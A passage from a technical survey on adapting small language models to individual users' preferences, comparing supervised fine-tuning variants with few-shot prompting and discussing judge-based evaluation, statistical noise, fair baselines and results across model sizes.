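Separate SFT trains a different set of weights for each user or group. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, call it "SFT per group" and apply it to multiple-choice surveys. For a group $g$ whose members give answer $y$ to question $x$ with frequency $P_H(y \mid x, g)$, the loss is

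$$L_{\text{separate}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim P_H(\cdot \mid x, g)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

They pick a question, then draw an answer with probability equal to the share of the group that gave it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so this trains the model to reproduce the group's disagreements as well as its most common answer.

Context-conditioned SFT trains one model for many users but puts examples from the relevant user or group, $c_g$, in the input:

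$$L_{\text{context}} = -\mathbb{E}_{g,\; x,\; y \sim P_H(\cdot \mid x, g)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid c_g, x)\big].$$

Each training step picks a group, places some of its answered questions in the prompt, and trains the model on the group's answer to another question. Zhao, Dang and Grover call this "In-Context Finetune", and their prompts show what percentage of the group chose each option. Singh and colleagues' version, Pref-FT, puts preference pairs from one user in the prompt and trains the model on that user's preferred answer to a new question. Training doesn't use the rejected answer to the new question, but the prompt still includes the rejected answers from the example pairs.

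The names can be confusing. Singh and colleagues credit Pref-FT to *Group Preference Optimization* and label it "GPO" in one set of results, but that paper's method trains a separate small transformer to predict preferences and leaves the language model unchanged. Singh and colleagues also use Pref-FT as the SFT baseline in tests with simulated users, but a plain SFT model in their study with real people.

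| | Pooled SFT | Separate SFT | Context-conditioned SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for training | Preferred answers from all users | Preferred answers from one user or group | Preferred answers from many users, each with other examples from the same user |
| Stored for each user | Nothing | An adapter or a full copy of the weights | The user's examples, as text |
| When a new user arrives | She gets the shared model | The developer collects her answers and trains on them | Her examples go into the prompt |

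Suppose the developer of the phone assistant has eight pairs from each of 10,000 users. Pooled SFT combines our user's eight short answers with 79,992 answers from other users. If most people marked the longer answer, the assistant will become more long-winded for her too.

With separate SFT, the model trains on her eight answers alone, which come to about 160 tokens. The phone stores a 12-megabyte adapter, and her prompts stay short. When she marks more answers, the phone has to train the adapter again to use them. Zhao, Dang and Grover tested separate SFT for individuals on only one of their 15 survey topics, because training a model for each of about a thousand people was impractical. Separate training is more practical if each phone trains only its own adapter, but the phone then needs enough memory for training.

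With context-conditioned SFT, the developer trains on the other users before our user installs the app, and her prompts are as long as in few-shot prompting. The training works best if users disagree about the same questions. Someone who prefers the three-paragraph explanation of bread dough supplies a different target for a question our user also answered, and the model can predict both targets only by using the examples in the prompt. If everyone in the training data agreed, the model could reach a low loss without using the examples.

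Each user's preferences must also be consistent. Singh and colleagues generated over a million synthetic preferences because collecting that many from people is difficult and expensive. When they labelled answers on behalf of simulated users with only brief descriptions, the labels were nearly random, with an entropy (a measure of unpredictability) of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. More detailed descriptions reduced the entropy to 0.13.

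### What SFT leaves out of a preference pair

SFT on preferred answers never lowers the probability of a rejected answer directly. It pushes down every alternative token in proportion to its probability, whether or not the user has objected to it. Preference optimisation looks at the gap between the two answers. Singh and colleagues write this gap, or margin, as

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

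where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this training began. The method they mainly use, IPO, trains $h$ towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5.

The SFT loss contains only $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Suppose training raises the log probability of the short answer the user preferred from −30 to −25, and that of the long answer the user rejected from −210 to −203. This can happen because the two answers share facts and vocabulary. The SFT loss has improved by 5, but the margin is $5 - 7 = -2$, so the model has moved slightly towards the rejected answer.

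SFT also trains the assistant to imitate the preferred answer, even if it was only the better of two poor answers. If our user had to choose between a 120-word answer and a 250-word one, she would pick the shorter one. SFT would train the assistant to write 120 words, even though she would prefer 20. The pair shows that she prefers shorter answers, but SFT loses this information because it discards the rejected answer.

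### Overfitting, forgetting and averaging

The loss keeps falling until the model gives the training answers a probability of 1. An adapter with 6 million trainable numbers and only 160 tokens to fit can get close to this by memorising eight sentences. The training loss can be just as low for that model as for one that has learned to write short answers in plain words, so a developer has to test the model on new questions. Zhao, Dang and Grover used the score on validation data to decide when to stop training, but every pair our user sets aside for validation leaves fewer for training. Schmidt and colleagues warn that relying on this loss alone can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, and they point to recent methods that add a term to preserve that variety.

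Forgetting shows up on tasks outside the training data. Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics, reasoning and code with two sets of settings. Here are its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Test | Before SFT | After SFT, batches of 128 | After SFT, batches of about 4,000 |
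|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| ARC | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Both versions learned mathematics, but performance on science fell more than three times as much in the version trained with small batches. Pareja and colleagues suggest that large batches give less noisy gradients and so keep the weights closer to their original values. This is a hypothesis, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the comparison shows that an SFT baseline can do well on its target task but get worse at others, which a test of the user's preferences alone would miss.

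The choice of training data also matters. In experiments by Harada and colleagues, training on FLAN, a collection of older language tasks, lowered scores on most tests. The best predictor of improvement was low perplexity, $e^{L/n}$, the exponential of the average loss per token. (The three-token answer above starts with a perplexity of 4.6.) Models improved more when they could already predict the training data fairly well than when its subject matched the test. If the same holds for preferences, answers that the assistant wrote and the user picked should be safer training data than answers by other writers. Harada and colleagues did not test this case or any model below 7 billion parameters.

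Averaging over users who disagree is a problem for pooled SFT in particular. With Gârbacea's 60–40 split between users who want direct answers and users who want caveats, the SFT loss is lowest when the model is direct 60% of the time. Such a model satisfies $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of requests, fewer than the 60% it would satisfy by always being direct. A low sampling temperature brings the result closer to 60% by making the model favour the majority's style. Matching the split in the data is an advantage, however, when the model is supposed to reproduce a group's spread of opinions.

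### Training settings for small models

The three most important settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each update; the batch size, which is the number of examples that contribute to each update; and the number of epochs, which is how many times training goes through the data. Most published advice on these settings comes from training base models to follow instructions, with far more data than one user provides.

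Pareja and colleagues varied these settings while fully fine-tuning four base models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, mostly on about 825,000 synthetic examples. Granite 7B's best MT-Bench score was 6.41 with batches of 128 examples, 6.77 with 3,840 and 6.83 with 7,680, but reaching those scores took 1.8, 4.4 and 8.6 million training examples respectively, counting repeats. Small batches were ahead early in training, so they could be the better choice with a fixed computing budget. A developer with one machine can imitate large batches by adding up the gradients from several small ones before each update.

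The advantage was also much smaller for the one Llama model in the study. Llama 3.2 3B scored 5.00 on MT-Bench with large batches and a constant learning rate, and 4.97 with batches of 128 and a learning rate that fell over time. With only one run of each, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. But the large-batch version kept more general knowledge, scoring 0.57 against 0.55 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and 0.78 against 0.74 on ARC.

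For Granite 7B, raising the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.76 to 6.47. Mistral 7B did best at $10^{-6}$, the lowest rate that Pareja and colleagues tried on it, so a good rate for one model may be far too high for another of the same size. Two common refinements, warming up the learning rate at the start and reducing it towards the end, made little difference to the final scores. Runs with a higher training loss tended to finish with better test scores, so a low training loss is poor evidence of a well-trained baseline.

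Harada and colleagues used only 1,000 examples in most of their runs, and training on 20,000 brought no consistent gain in accuracy. Their settings are below, along with those that Zhao, Dang and Grover used when they had 15 or 20 survey questions to train on:

| Study | Models and method | Training data | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareja and colleagues | Granite 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, full | Hundreds of thousands of examples | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3,840 or more | Up to 10 |
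| Harada and colleagues | 7–9B models, full | 1,000 examples | $10^{-5}$ | 32 | 10 |
| Harada and colleagues | 7–9B models, LoRA | 1,000 examples | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 128 | 10 |
| Zhao, Dang and Grover | Alpaca 7B, LoRA | 15 questions | $10^{-4}$ | 8 | Stopped by validation score |
| Zhao, Dang and Grover | Llama 2 13B chat, LoRA | 20 questions | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 8 | Stopped by validation score |

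The studies roughly agree on the learning rate for full fine-tuning, apart from Mistral, but their rates for LoRA differ by a factor of 50. The number of updates may partly explain this difference, because a very low rate needs many updates to have any effect. The advice to use large batches depends on having a large dataset, since a batch of 3,840 would be bigger than the whole training set in Harada and colleagues' main runs.

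None of these results comes from a model of 1 billion parameters or from one person's preferred answers. With eight answers in a single batch, ten epochs are only ten updates. At LoRA's lowest learning rate in the table, ten updates would probably leave the phone assistant almost unchanged, and a paper that used this as its SFT baseline would effectively be comparing its new method with an untrained model. The settings used by Zhao, Dang and Grover are a better starting point because their datasets were nearly as small. A developer could then tune the learning rate and the number of updates on other users with eight pairs each, and use the same values for our user without holding out any of her pairs for validation.

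## How adaptation is measured and what a fair comparison keeps equal

Tuning a baseline requires a score for each setting, and the same score is later used to compare methods. Most papers get it from a judge, a large language model instructed to rate or compare other models' answers. Judges are cheap and fast, but most judge-based benchmarks measure whether an answer is good in general, so an answer can score well and still be wrong for a particular user.

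### Win rates and what they reward

To compute a win rate, a judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this for 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. Small models lose nearly every comparison against such a strong opponent, which makes it hard to tell methods apart. This is why Zhao and colleagues reported win rates of only about 8% for base models with URIAL prompts. Singh and colleagues instead use the unadapted model as the opponent, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

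Judges tend to favor the answer they see first. Suppose a new method gives the better answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, the worse one in 10, and an equally good one in 60. A judge that picks the first answer whenever it finds no difference would give the method a win rate of 90% if its answers always came first and 30% if they always came second. Showing each pair in both orders and counting a split verdict as half a win gives 60%. Singh and colleagues also use both orders but discard split verdicts, which in this example would leave 30 wins out of 40, or 75%. Two papers that treat split verdicts differently can therefore report different win rates for the same answers.

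Judges often prefer longer answers too, though the bias varies from one judge to another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three judge models but not in a fourth, Skywork, and warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such quirks. AlpacaEval 2.0 has a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. It fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, roughly

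$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's taste for length, $a$ covers everything else, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a probability. (The full version also allows for the difficulty of each prompt.) The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. With $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.6$ and $\Delta = 1$, the ordinary win rate is 60% and the length-controlled one is 45%, so the system was winning only because it wrote more.

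Neither the ordinary win rate nor the length-controlled one measures how well a model meets the phone user's preference for short answers. The ordinary win rate favours longer answers, and length control removes that bias without rewarding brevity. A study of preferences like hers should report average answer length separately for users who want short answers and users who want long ones.

### Ratings on a scale

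MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and averages GPT-4's scores out of 10 for the two turns. This average can reverse the ranking from the first turn. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which used URIAL's single-turn examples, GPT-4-Base scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 7.49 and 5.86. Mistral therefore had the higher average, 6.67 to 6.50, despite its lower first-turn score.

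Just-Eval, the benchmark that Lin and colleagues created for URIAL, has 800 general queries and 200 unsafe ones. Its judge rates answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Depth means thoroughness and detail, so an assistant that learned the phone user's preference would score lower on it. Averages also hide occasional severe failures. A model that scores 5 on nine answers and 1 on a tenth that never ends still averages 4.6. Ponce and Etchegoyhen therefore counted endless outputs and unrequested code separately.

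### Scoring the fit to one user

The simplest way to personalise a win rate is to give the judge a description of the user and ask which answer that person would prefer. The judge's general biases remain, however. If it likes formal answers, a method can raise its score by making every answer more formal, without learning anything about the user. *APM* (2026) avoids this problem for unpersonalised baselines by using simulated users with randomly assigned tastes. The score of an answer $y$ for user $u$ is

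$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y),$$

where $J_j(y)$ is the judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows style $j$, and $p_{u,j}$ is positive if the user likes that style and negative if she dislikes it. Because the random tastes average zero, a model that ignores the user has an expected score of zero whatever the judge's biases. If the judge rates every answer one point too formal, the error raises the score for users who like formality and lowers it for those who don't. The proof covers only models that ignore the user, so the judge's errors can still distort a personalised model's score.

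Accuracy at predicting a user's choices needs no judge. The model reads two answers, predicts which one the user preferred, and scores a point if it matches her actual choice. Guessing gets 50%. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a test of this kind from the choices of 854 real users in two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. These are the accuracies of two Llama instruct models with and without selected examples of the user's earlier choices:

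| Model | Chatbot Arena, no examples | Chatbot Arena, with examples | PRISM, no examples | PRISM, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 57.8% |

The examples helped only the larger model, although the Chatbot Arena figures have margins of error of about 4 points. All the scores are low, partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five judge models strongly disagreed. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the model can write the kind of answer it recognises as preferred. For example, a phone assistant might pick the short answer a user prefers from every pair and still write three paragraphs when asked a question.

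*YNTP-100* compares the model's reply with the one the user actually wrote, using measures of meaning, shared wording, length and vocabulary. This works for a model that drafts messages on someone's behalf. It doesn't suit an assistant, since a user who asks why bread rises hasn't written the answer she wants. (For surveys with fixed options, researchers use an alignment score that compares the model's distribution of answers with people's.)

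Asking users is the most direct test, but researchers seldom do it. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, surveyed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a major language-technology conference. Only two ran studies with real end users. Seventeen used model judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. But human studies are usually small, and a person who rates an answer in a few minutes can't say whether she would still like that style after a month.

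### How well model judges track individual users

Model judges agree closely with people when both work from the same written description. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human annotators and a judge built on Qwen2.5-32B scored 2,830 pairs of answers against personalised criteria and favored the same answer in 97.5% of cases. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge matched the majority view of nine graduate students 90% of the time, but the students were judging on behalf of other people whose profiles they had read. Such agreement shows that the judge interprets a profile much as other readers do, but not whether the person described would make the same choice.

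Judges do much worse when the target is a person's own choice. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to predict how 32 trained annotators had compared pairs of answers, with "neutral" as a third option. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Without examples from the annotator, the judges averaged 45% accuracy on harmlessness and 50% on helpfulness. With the setup He and colleagues recommend, which adds eight of the annotator's earlier judgments with spoken explanations, accuracy reached 58% and 56%. Overall, however, they found no significant gain over always predicting each annotator's most frequent choice.

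The judges' predictions did reflect some individual preferences. On the 20–23% of items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted the annotator's choice 36–37% of the time, whereas predicting the majority's choice would always be wrong. The annotators in He and colleagues' study did not repeat any judgments, so nobody knows how consistent they were or how high a perfect judge could score.

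The four judge models in that study are now old, but more recent work also finds large gaps between judges and people. Balepur and colleagues interviewed 21 researchers who used a tool that writes personalised research reports. They were satisfied with 73% of its output. Four judges then tried to predict which outputs had satisfied the researchers, and none did better than always guessing the more common verdict. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested whether judges notice answers that make too little use of what is known about the user. Human annotators caught 94.4% of these errors, and the best reported judge caught 63.9%.

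These errors can favor the new method. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found that people rated personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while model judges gave the personalized answers inflated scores. In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study with 47 listeners, the judge rated 17% of the episodes as matching the listener's interests when the listener did not.

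Adding more judges may not help much. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, compared eight judges and found that five of the strongest-known models agreed more with one another than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight was less accurate than one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. Having a judge report its certainty is more promising. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) found low overall agreement between judges and people, but agreement above 80% on two-way choices where the judge reported high certainty. A paper that keeps only high-certainty judgments should also report how many comparisons it dropped.

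Another problem arises when one model both creates the training preferences and judges the results, because the method may learn that model's idea of a user. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* repeated every comparison with a second judge to check for this. The two judges agreed on the favorite teaching style of 79% of the simulated students. Two of the paper's authors also labelled comparisons by hand and agreed on only 69.6% of those they both labelled, so even people find it hard to judge for someone else.

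### How large a gain has to be

Even a perfect judge gives a noisy result, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the questions users might ask. For a true win rate $p$ and $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 1.8 percentage points for a system that is exactly as good as its opponent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. About 95% of the time, its measured win rate would fall between 46.5% and 53.5%.

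The noise is larger when a paper compares two methods by their win rates against the same opponent. Suppose SFT wins 50% of its comparisons and a new method wins 53%. If the two results were independent, the difference would have a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.8 \approx 2.5$ points, so the 3-point gain could easily be chance.

A paired test compares the two methods' verdicts on each prompt. Suppose that, out of 805 prompts, the methods get the same verdict on 684, the new method alone wins 73, and SFT alone wins 48. The difference is $(73-48)/805 = 3.1$ points. Only the 121 prompts with different verdicts contribute noise, so the standard error falls to about $\sqrt{121}/805 = 1.4$ points. The gain is now 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual if the methods were equally good.

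That test still treats each trained model as fixed. Training again with a different random seed would produce a different model, because the seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of a LoRA adapter. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each method has a standard error of 2.8 points from this source alone. Five runs of each would reduce it to 1.3 points. Prompting also needs to be repeated with different examples, because the choice of examples affects the results. Zhao and colleagues drew five random sets of examples for each prompt size, while He and colleagues used a single draw for each condition and acknowledge that this leaves some variation unmeasured.

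In personalised tests, one person often gives several verdicts and may favour the same method's style in all of them. Suppose 50 people each compare answers to 11 questions, about the size of Singh and colleagues' human study. If verdicts from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 550 comparisons carry as much information as $550/(1 + 10 \times 0.1) = 275$ independent ones. The standard error of a 50% win rate is then 3.0 percentage points instead of 2.1. Adding people would reduce this error more than adding questions per person.

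### What to keep equal

A difference between two methods is informative only if nothing else could have caused it. These are the conditions most likely to differ by accident:

| Keep equal | Reason |
|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | An instruct model already benefits from its developer's training, which would otherwise count as part of one method's gain. |
| Information about the user | A method that sees the rejected answers, or a written profile, may win because of the extra information. |
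| Number of examples | Eight pairs reveal more about a user than two, whichever method uses them. |
| Tuning effort | A search over settings improves almost any method, so a baseline with default settings starts behind. |
| Decoding settings | Temperature and repetition penalties change answer quality, especially for base models. |
| Answer length | Judges may reward extra words, and a tight length limit can cut off one method's answers. |
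| Training seeds | The best of five runs will usually beat a single run of an equally good method. |

For equal tuning effort, each method should get the same number of trials and keep its own best setting, even if the settings differ. The trials must use different questions from the final test, because gains on the questions used for tuning may not carry over to others. When Zhao and colleagues chose a fourth example for Mistral-7B-v0.2 by its effect on MT-Bench, the first-turn score rose from 7.00 to 7.52, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 8.22% to 7.53%.

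Choosing decoding settings requires similar judgment. Ponce and Etchegoyhen applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 to the base models but not to the instruct models, because base models are more likely to get stuck repeating text. Using the same setting for both would have been simpler to describe but would probably have put the base models at a disadvantage. When the best settings differ between methods, a paper can report each method's results with both shared settings and the best settings for that method.

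Answer length should be allowed to vary when it is part of the preference. If every method had to write 100 words, none could satisfy the phone user. The methods should instead share a maximum length, and the paper should report how much each one wrote.

Some differences are part of the methods themselves. Context-conditioned SFT learns from thousands of other users before it sees the phone user's eight pairs, and few-shot prompting does not. Removing this difference would change the method, but a paper can report how much data from other users each method needed.

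### Two controls that are often missing

A personalised model may beat its starting model only because training made it better at answering questions in general. To test this, a researcher can train the same starting model on everyone's preference pairs, with the same objective and amount of data but no information about who made each choice. Suppose the personalised model wins 70% of comparisons with the starting model, and this pooled model wins 66%. Most of the improvement then comes from learning what users in general prefer, and much less from fitting each user. The gap between the two win rates doesn't exactly measure the benefit of personalisation, so the researcher should also compare the two trained models directly.

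This control takes less work with few-shot prompting, because it only requires replacing the user's examples with the same number from someone else. He et al. did this with their judges, which were 47.7% accurate on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness with the right annotator's examples, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% with other annotators' examples. On the phone, swapping in another user's eight pairs would show whether the assistant had learned her taste or only what a good answer looks like in general.

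The other control puts a true description of the user in the prompt, such as "This user prefers short answers in plain words." It gives a rough ceiling for methods that must infer the preference from examples, and it helps explain why a method fails. If the model satisfies the user 90% of the time with the description and 60% with her eight pairs, it can write the answers she wants but has trouble inferring what they are. If both figures are 60%, the model may be too weak to follow the preference even when told it, and more examples are unlikely to help. Singh and colleagues' FSPO results include this control and, it appears, a pooled model trained with IPO.

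The ceiling is only rough because a model trained on preferences may write better answers than an untrained one given a perfect description of the user. Such a description is also hard to get outside simulations, where researchers write it first and derive the user's choices from it. For real people, researchers often have only demographic details, which are a poor substitute. In Ryan and colleagues' test on PRISM, adding these details raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 51.7% to 55.0%, but left Llama 3.3 70B at about 54%, below the 57.8% it reached with examples of the user's choices.

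## How the two methods compare as models get smaller

In Ryan and colleagues' test, a user's earlier choices helped a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but did not help one with 3 billion. The benefit of examples also often grew with model size when OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. If small models get little out of examples, SFT should have its biggest advantage over prompting in models small enough to run on a phone.

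### Three examples against a developer's training

Ponce and Etchegoyhen looked for this effect in two model families, taking a larger and a smaller model from each. They gave every base model a plain prompt and then the URIAL prompt, with its three fixed examples and general instructions. They compared both with the developer's instruct version. GPT-4o scored the answers to Just-Eval's queries from 1 to 5. These are the English averages, leaving out safety:

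| Model | Base, plain prompt | Base with URIAL | Instruct version | Instruct lead over URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 0.32 |

(An appendix to the paper gives 4.09 for EuroLLM 9B with URIAL. The five separate scores behind that figure are identical to the Spanish ones in the same table, so it is probably a copying error.)

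In both families, the gap between URIAL and the instruct version was larger for the smaller model. The near-tie for EuroLLM 9B is the least reliable of these results, because in Spanish and French URIAL trailed the same instruct model by 0.37 and 0.31 points, about as much as it trailed the 1.7-billion-parameter instruct model in English.

Yet URIAL raised the small models' scores more than the large ones'. Llama gained 0.71 points at 1B and 0.40 at 8B, and EuroLLM gained 1.28 at 1.7B and 0.49 at 9B. The share of the instruct version's lead over a plain prompt that URIAL recovers hardly depends on size for Llama, at 34% for the 8B model and 32% for the 1B model. For EuroLLM it falls from 96% to 80%. Small models prompted with URIAL give worse answers largely because their scores with a plain prompt are so much lower.

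URIAL's prompt cut the share of outputs containing unrequested code from 19% to 0.2% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 23.5% to 0.1% for EuroLLM 1.7B. Instruct models rarely add such code, so this part of URIAL's gain on small base models would not carry over to them.

### Runaway answers and safety

Here are the shares of English answers that never ended, along with the safety scores:

| Model | Never ended: plain | URIAL | Instruct | Safety: plain | URIAL | Instruct |
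|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.40% | 1.90% | 0.30% | 1.95 | 4.79 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.75% | 13.40% | 0.00% | 2.39 | 3.51 | 4.53 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.00% | 1.30% | 3.80% | 2.08 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 13.50% | 5.50% | 2.10% | 2.88 | 3.23 | 1.63 |

URIAL nearly tripled the share of runaway answers from Llama 3.2 1B, to 13.4%, but cut EuroLLM 1.7B's by more than half, so a prompt full of examples doesn't make every small model run on. The count in the paper's first version included only outputs that kept repeating the same characters, which made up 1.3% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers with URIAL. In most of the 13.4%, the model therefore probably kept producing new text, and a stopping rule like Han's might catch those answers.

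Runaway answers can't explain much of Llama 3.2 1B's shortfall. Suppose each of them got the lowest possible score of 1. The remaining answers would then average

$$\frac{2.70 - 0.134 \times 1}{0.866} \approx 2.96,$$

which is still far below the instruct version's 4.20.

On safety, URIAL brought both larger models close to their instruct versions but helped the smaller ones much less. Oddly, EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct scored 1.63, below its base model's 2.88. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the lack of preference training could be responsible, but that can't be the whole explanation, because EuroLLM 9B Instruct also lacked it and scored 5.00. The base model's score is also hard to interpret, since a garbled reply to a dangerous request may count as fairly safe.

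### Whether supervised fine-tuning explains the gap

On average, the instruct models score higher than the base models prompted with URIAL, and their lead grows as models shrink. This is an uneven comparison of SFT and prompting, because the instruct models learned from their developers' full training sets, while URIAL supplied three examples. EuroLLM is a better test of SFT because it had no preference training. The gap for its small model is 0.32 points, about a fifth of the gap for the small Llama model.

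The gap between URIAL and the instruct version of EuroLLM 1.7B is also smallest on the qualities closest to style. URIAL trailed by 0.10 points on engagement and 0.22 on clarity, compared with 0.41 on depth and 0.54 on helpfulness. A preference for plain words may therefore be easier to convey by prompting than an overall score suggests.

Preference training may not be the main reason Llama's gap is so much larger. In the first version of their paper, Ponce and Etchegoyhen also applied DPO to the small models, apart from Llama's instruct version:

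| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B base, plain prompt | 1.99 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base with URIAL | 2.70 | 2.88 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B base, plain prompt | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B base with URIAL | 2.96 | 3.12 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct | 3.28 | 3.46 |

DPO raised every average, but EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct still finished 0.74 points below Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. DPO barely changed EuroLLM's safety score, from 1.63 to 1.76, and cut the safety score of Llama 3.2 1B with URIAL from 3.51 to 1.89. One DPO run does not closely reproduce Meta's preference training, which differed in data and scale. Still, the result suggests that the lead of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct could also have other causes, such as better SFT data or a better base model.

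The two Llama models differ in more than size. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B from Llama 3.1 8B, according to *XQDT* (2026). Meta removed parts of the larger network (pruning) and trained what was left to imitate a larger model (distillation). A 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch might respond to examples differently.

The shortfall also appears in larger models. Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on a range of larger base models and found that only two, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, matched their instruct versions on the first turn of MT-Bench. Lin and colleagues had used both models when they introduced URIAL, so the prompt may suit them unusually well.

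### The same examples in the prompt or in training

A fairer test gives both methods the same examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. They used 23 difficult tasks, many involving reasoning, and gave the models only examples, with no task descriptions. A third method combined the two by fine-tuning the model on prompts that contained examples, then supplying examples again at test time. It resembles context-conditioned SFT, except that all the examples come from one task instead of many users.

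These are the average accuracies on new questions. For prompting, they come from the number of examples that worked best:

| Model | Examples available | Prompting | SFT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 30 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 57.1% | 52.8% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30 | 64.6% | 62.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | About 150 | 37.6% | 50.7% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | About 150 | 56.6% | 69.7% | 78.7% |
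| Gemma 2 27B | About 150 | 64.2% | 72.6% | 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting's lead over SFT was largest on the smallest model, at 10 points on the 2B model compared with 2 points on the 27B model. One would expect the opposite if small models couldn't use examples in a prompt. With about 150 examples, SFT led by 13 points on both the 2B and 9B models and by 8 points on the 27B model. The choice of method therefore mattered more for smaller models, but which method did better depended on the amount of data.

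Some of the differences depend on the type of fine-tuning and the tasks tested. When Bornschein and colleagues replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA on the 9B model, SFT's accuracy with 30 examples rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting. On a second set of 11 language tasks, with at most 100 examples each, SFT beat prompting by 77.7% to 74.9% on the 2B model, while the two roughly tied on the larger models.

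The results for the combined method are more dependable. It beat both single methods at every size in both sets of tasks, and it always helped the 2B model most. With 30 examples, it beat the better single method by 18 points on the 2B model, 12 on the 9B model and 8 on the 27B model. With about 150 examples, the 2B model using the combined method outscored the 27B model using prompting alone.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer and smaller models on relation extraction, the task of finding which people or things in a text are connected and how. Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt, instead of none, raised SmolLM2-360M's score by 14 to 21 points. Three models with 3 billion parameters gained less than 2 points on average, excluding two failed runs without examples.

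However, the paper's tests without examples in the prompt showed that context-conditioned SFT had mostly made the models dependent on examples and had taught them less about the task. This dependence was strongest below 1 billion parameters. An app that uses the method on a very small model therefore couldn't save time later by dropping the user's pairs from the prompt.

Unlike the phone user's preference, all these tasks have correct answers. Training also doesn't guarantee that a small model learns the right thing from the examples. Wang and colleagues' reward models were mostly unaffected by which answer the user had chosen.

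### Why small models might get less from examples

Missing knowledge may explain part of the gap, since small models know less and examples of good answers can't supply facts, but the Llama scores suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. On factuality, the 1B base model with URIAL scored 2.79, while its instruct version scored 3.92, close to the 4.02 of the 8B base model with URIAL. Unless Meta's later training added a great deal of knowledge, the 1B base model already had facts that the prompt failed to bring out.

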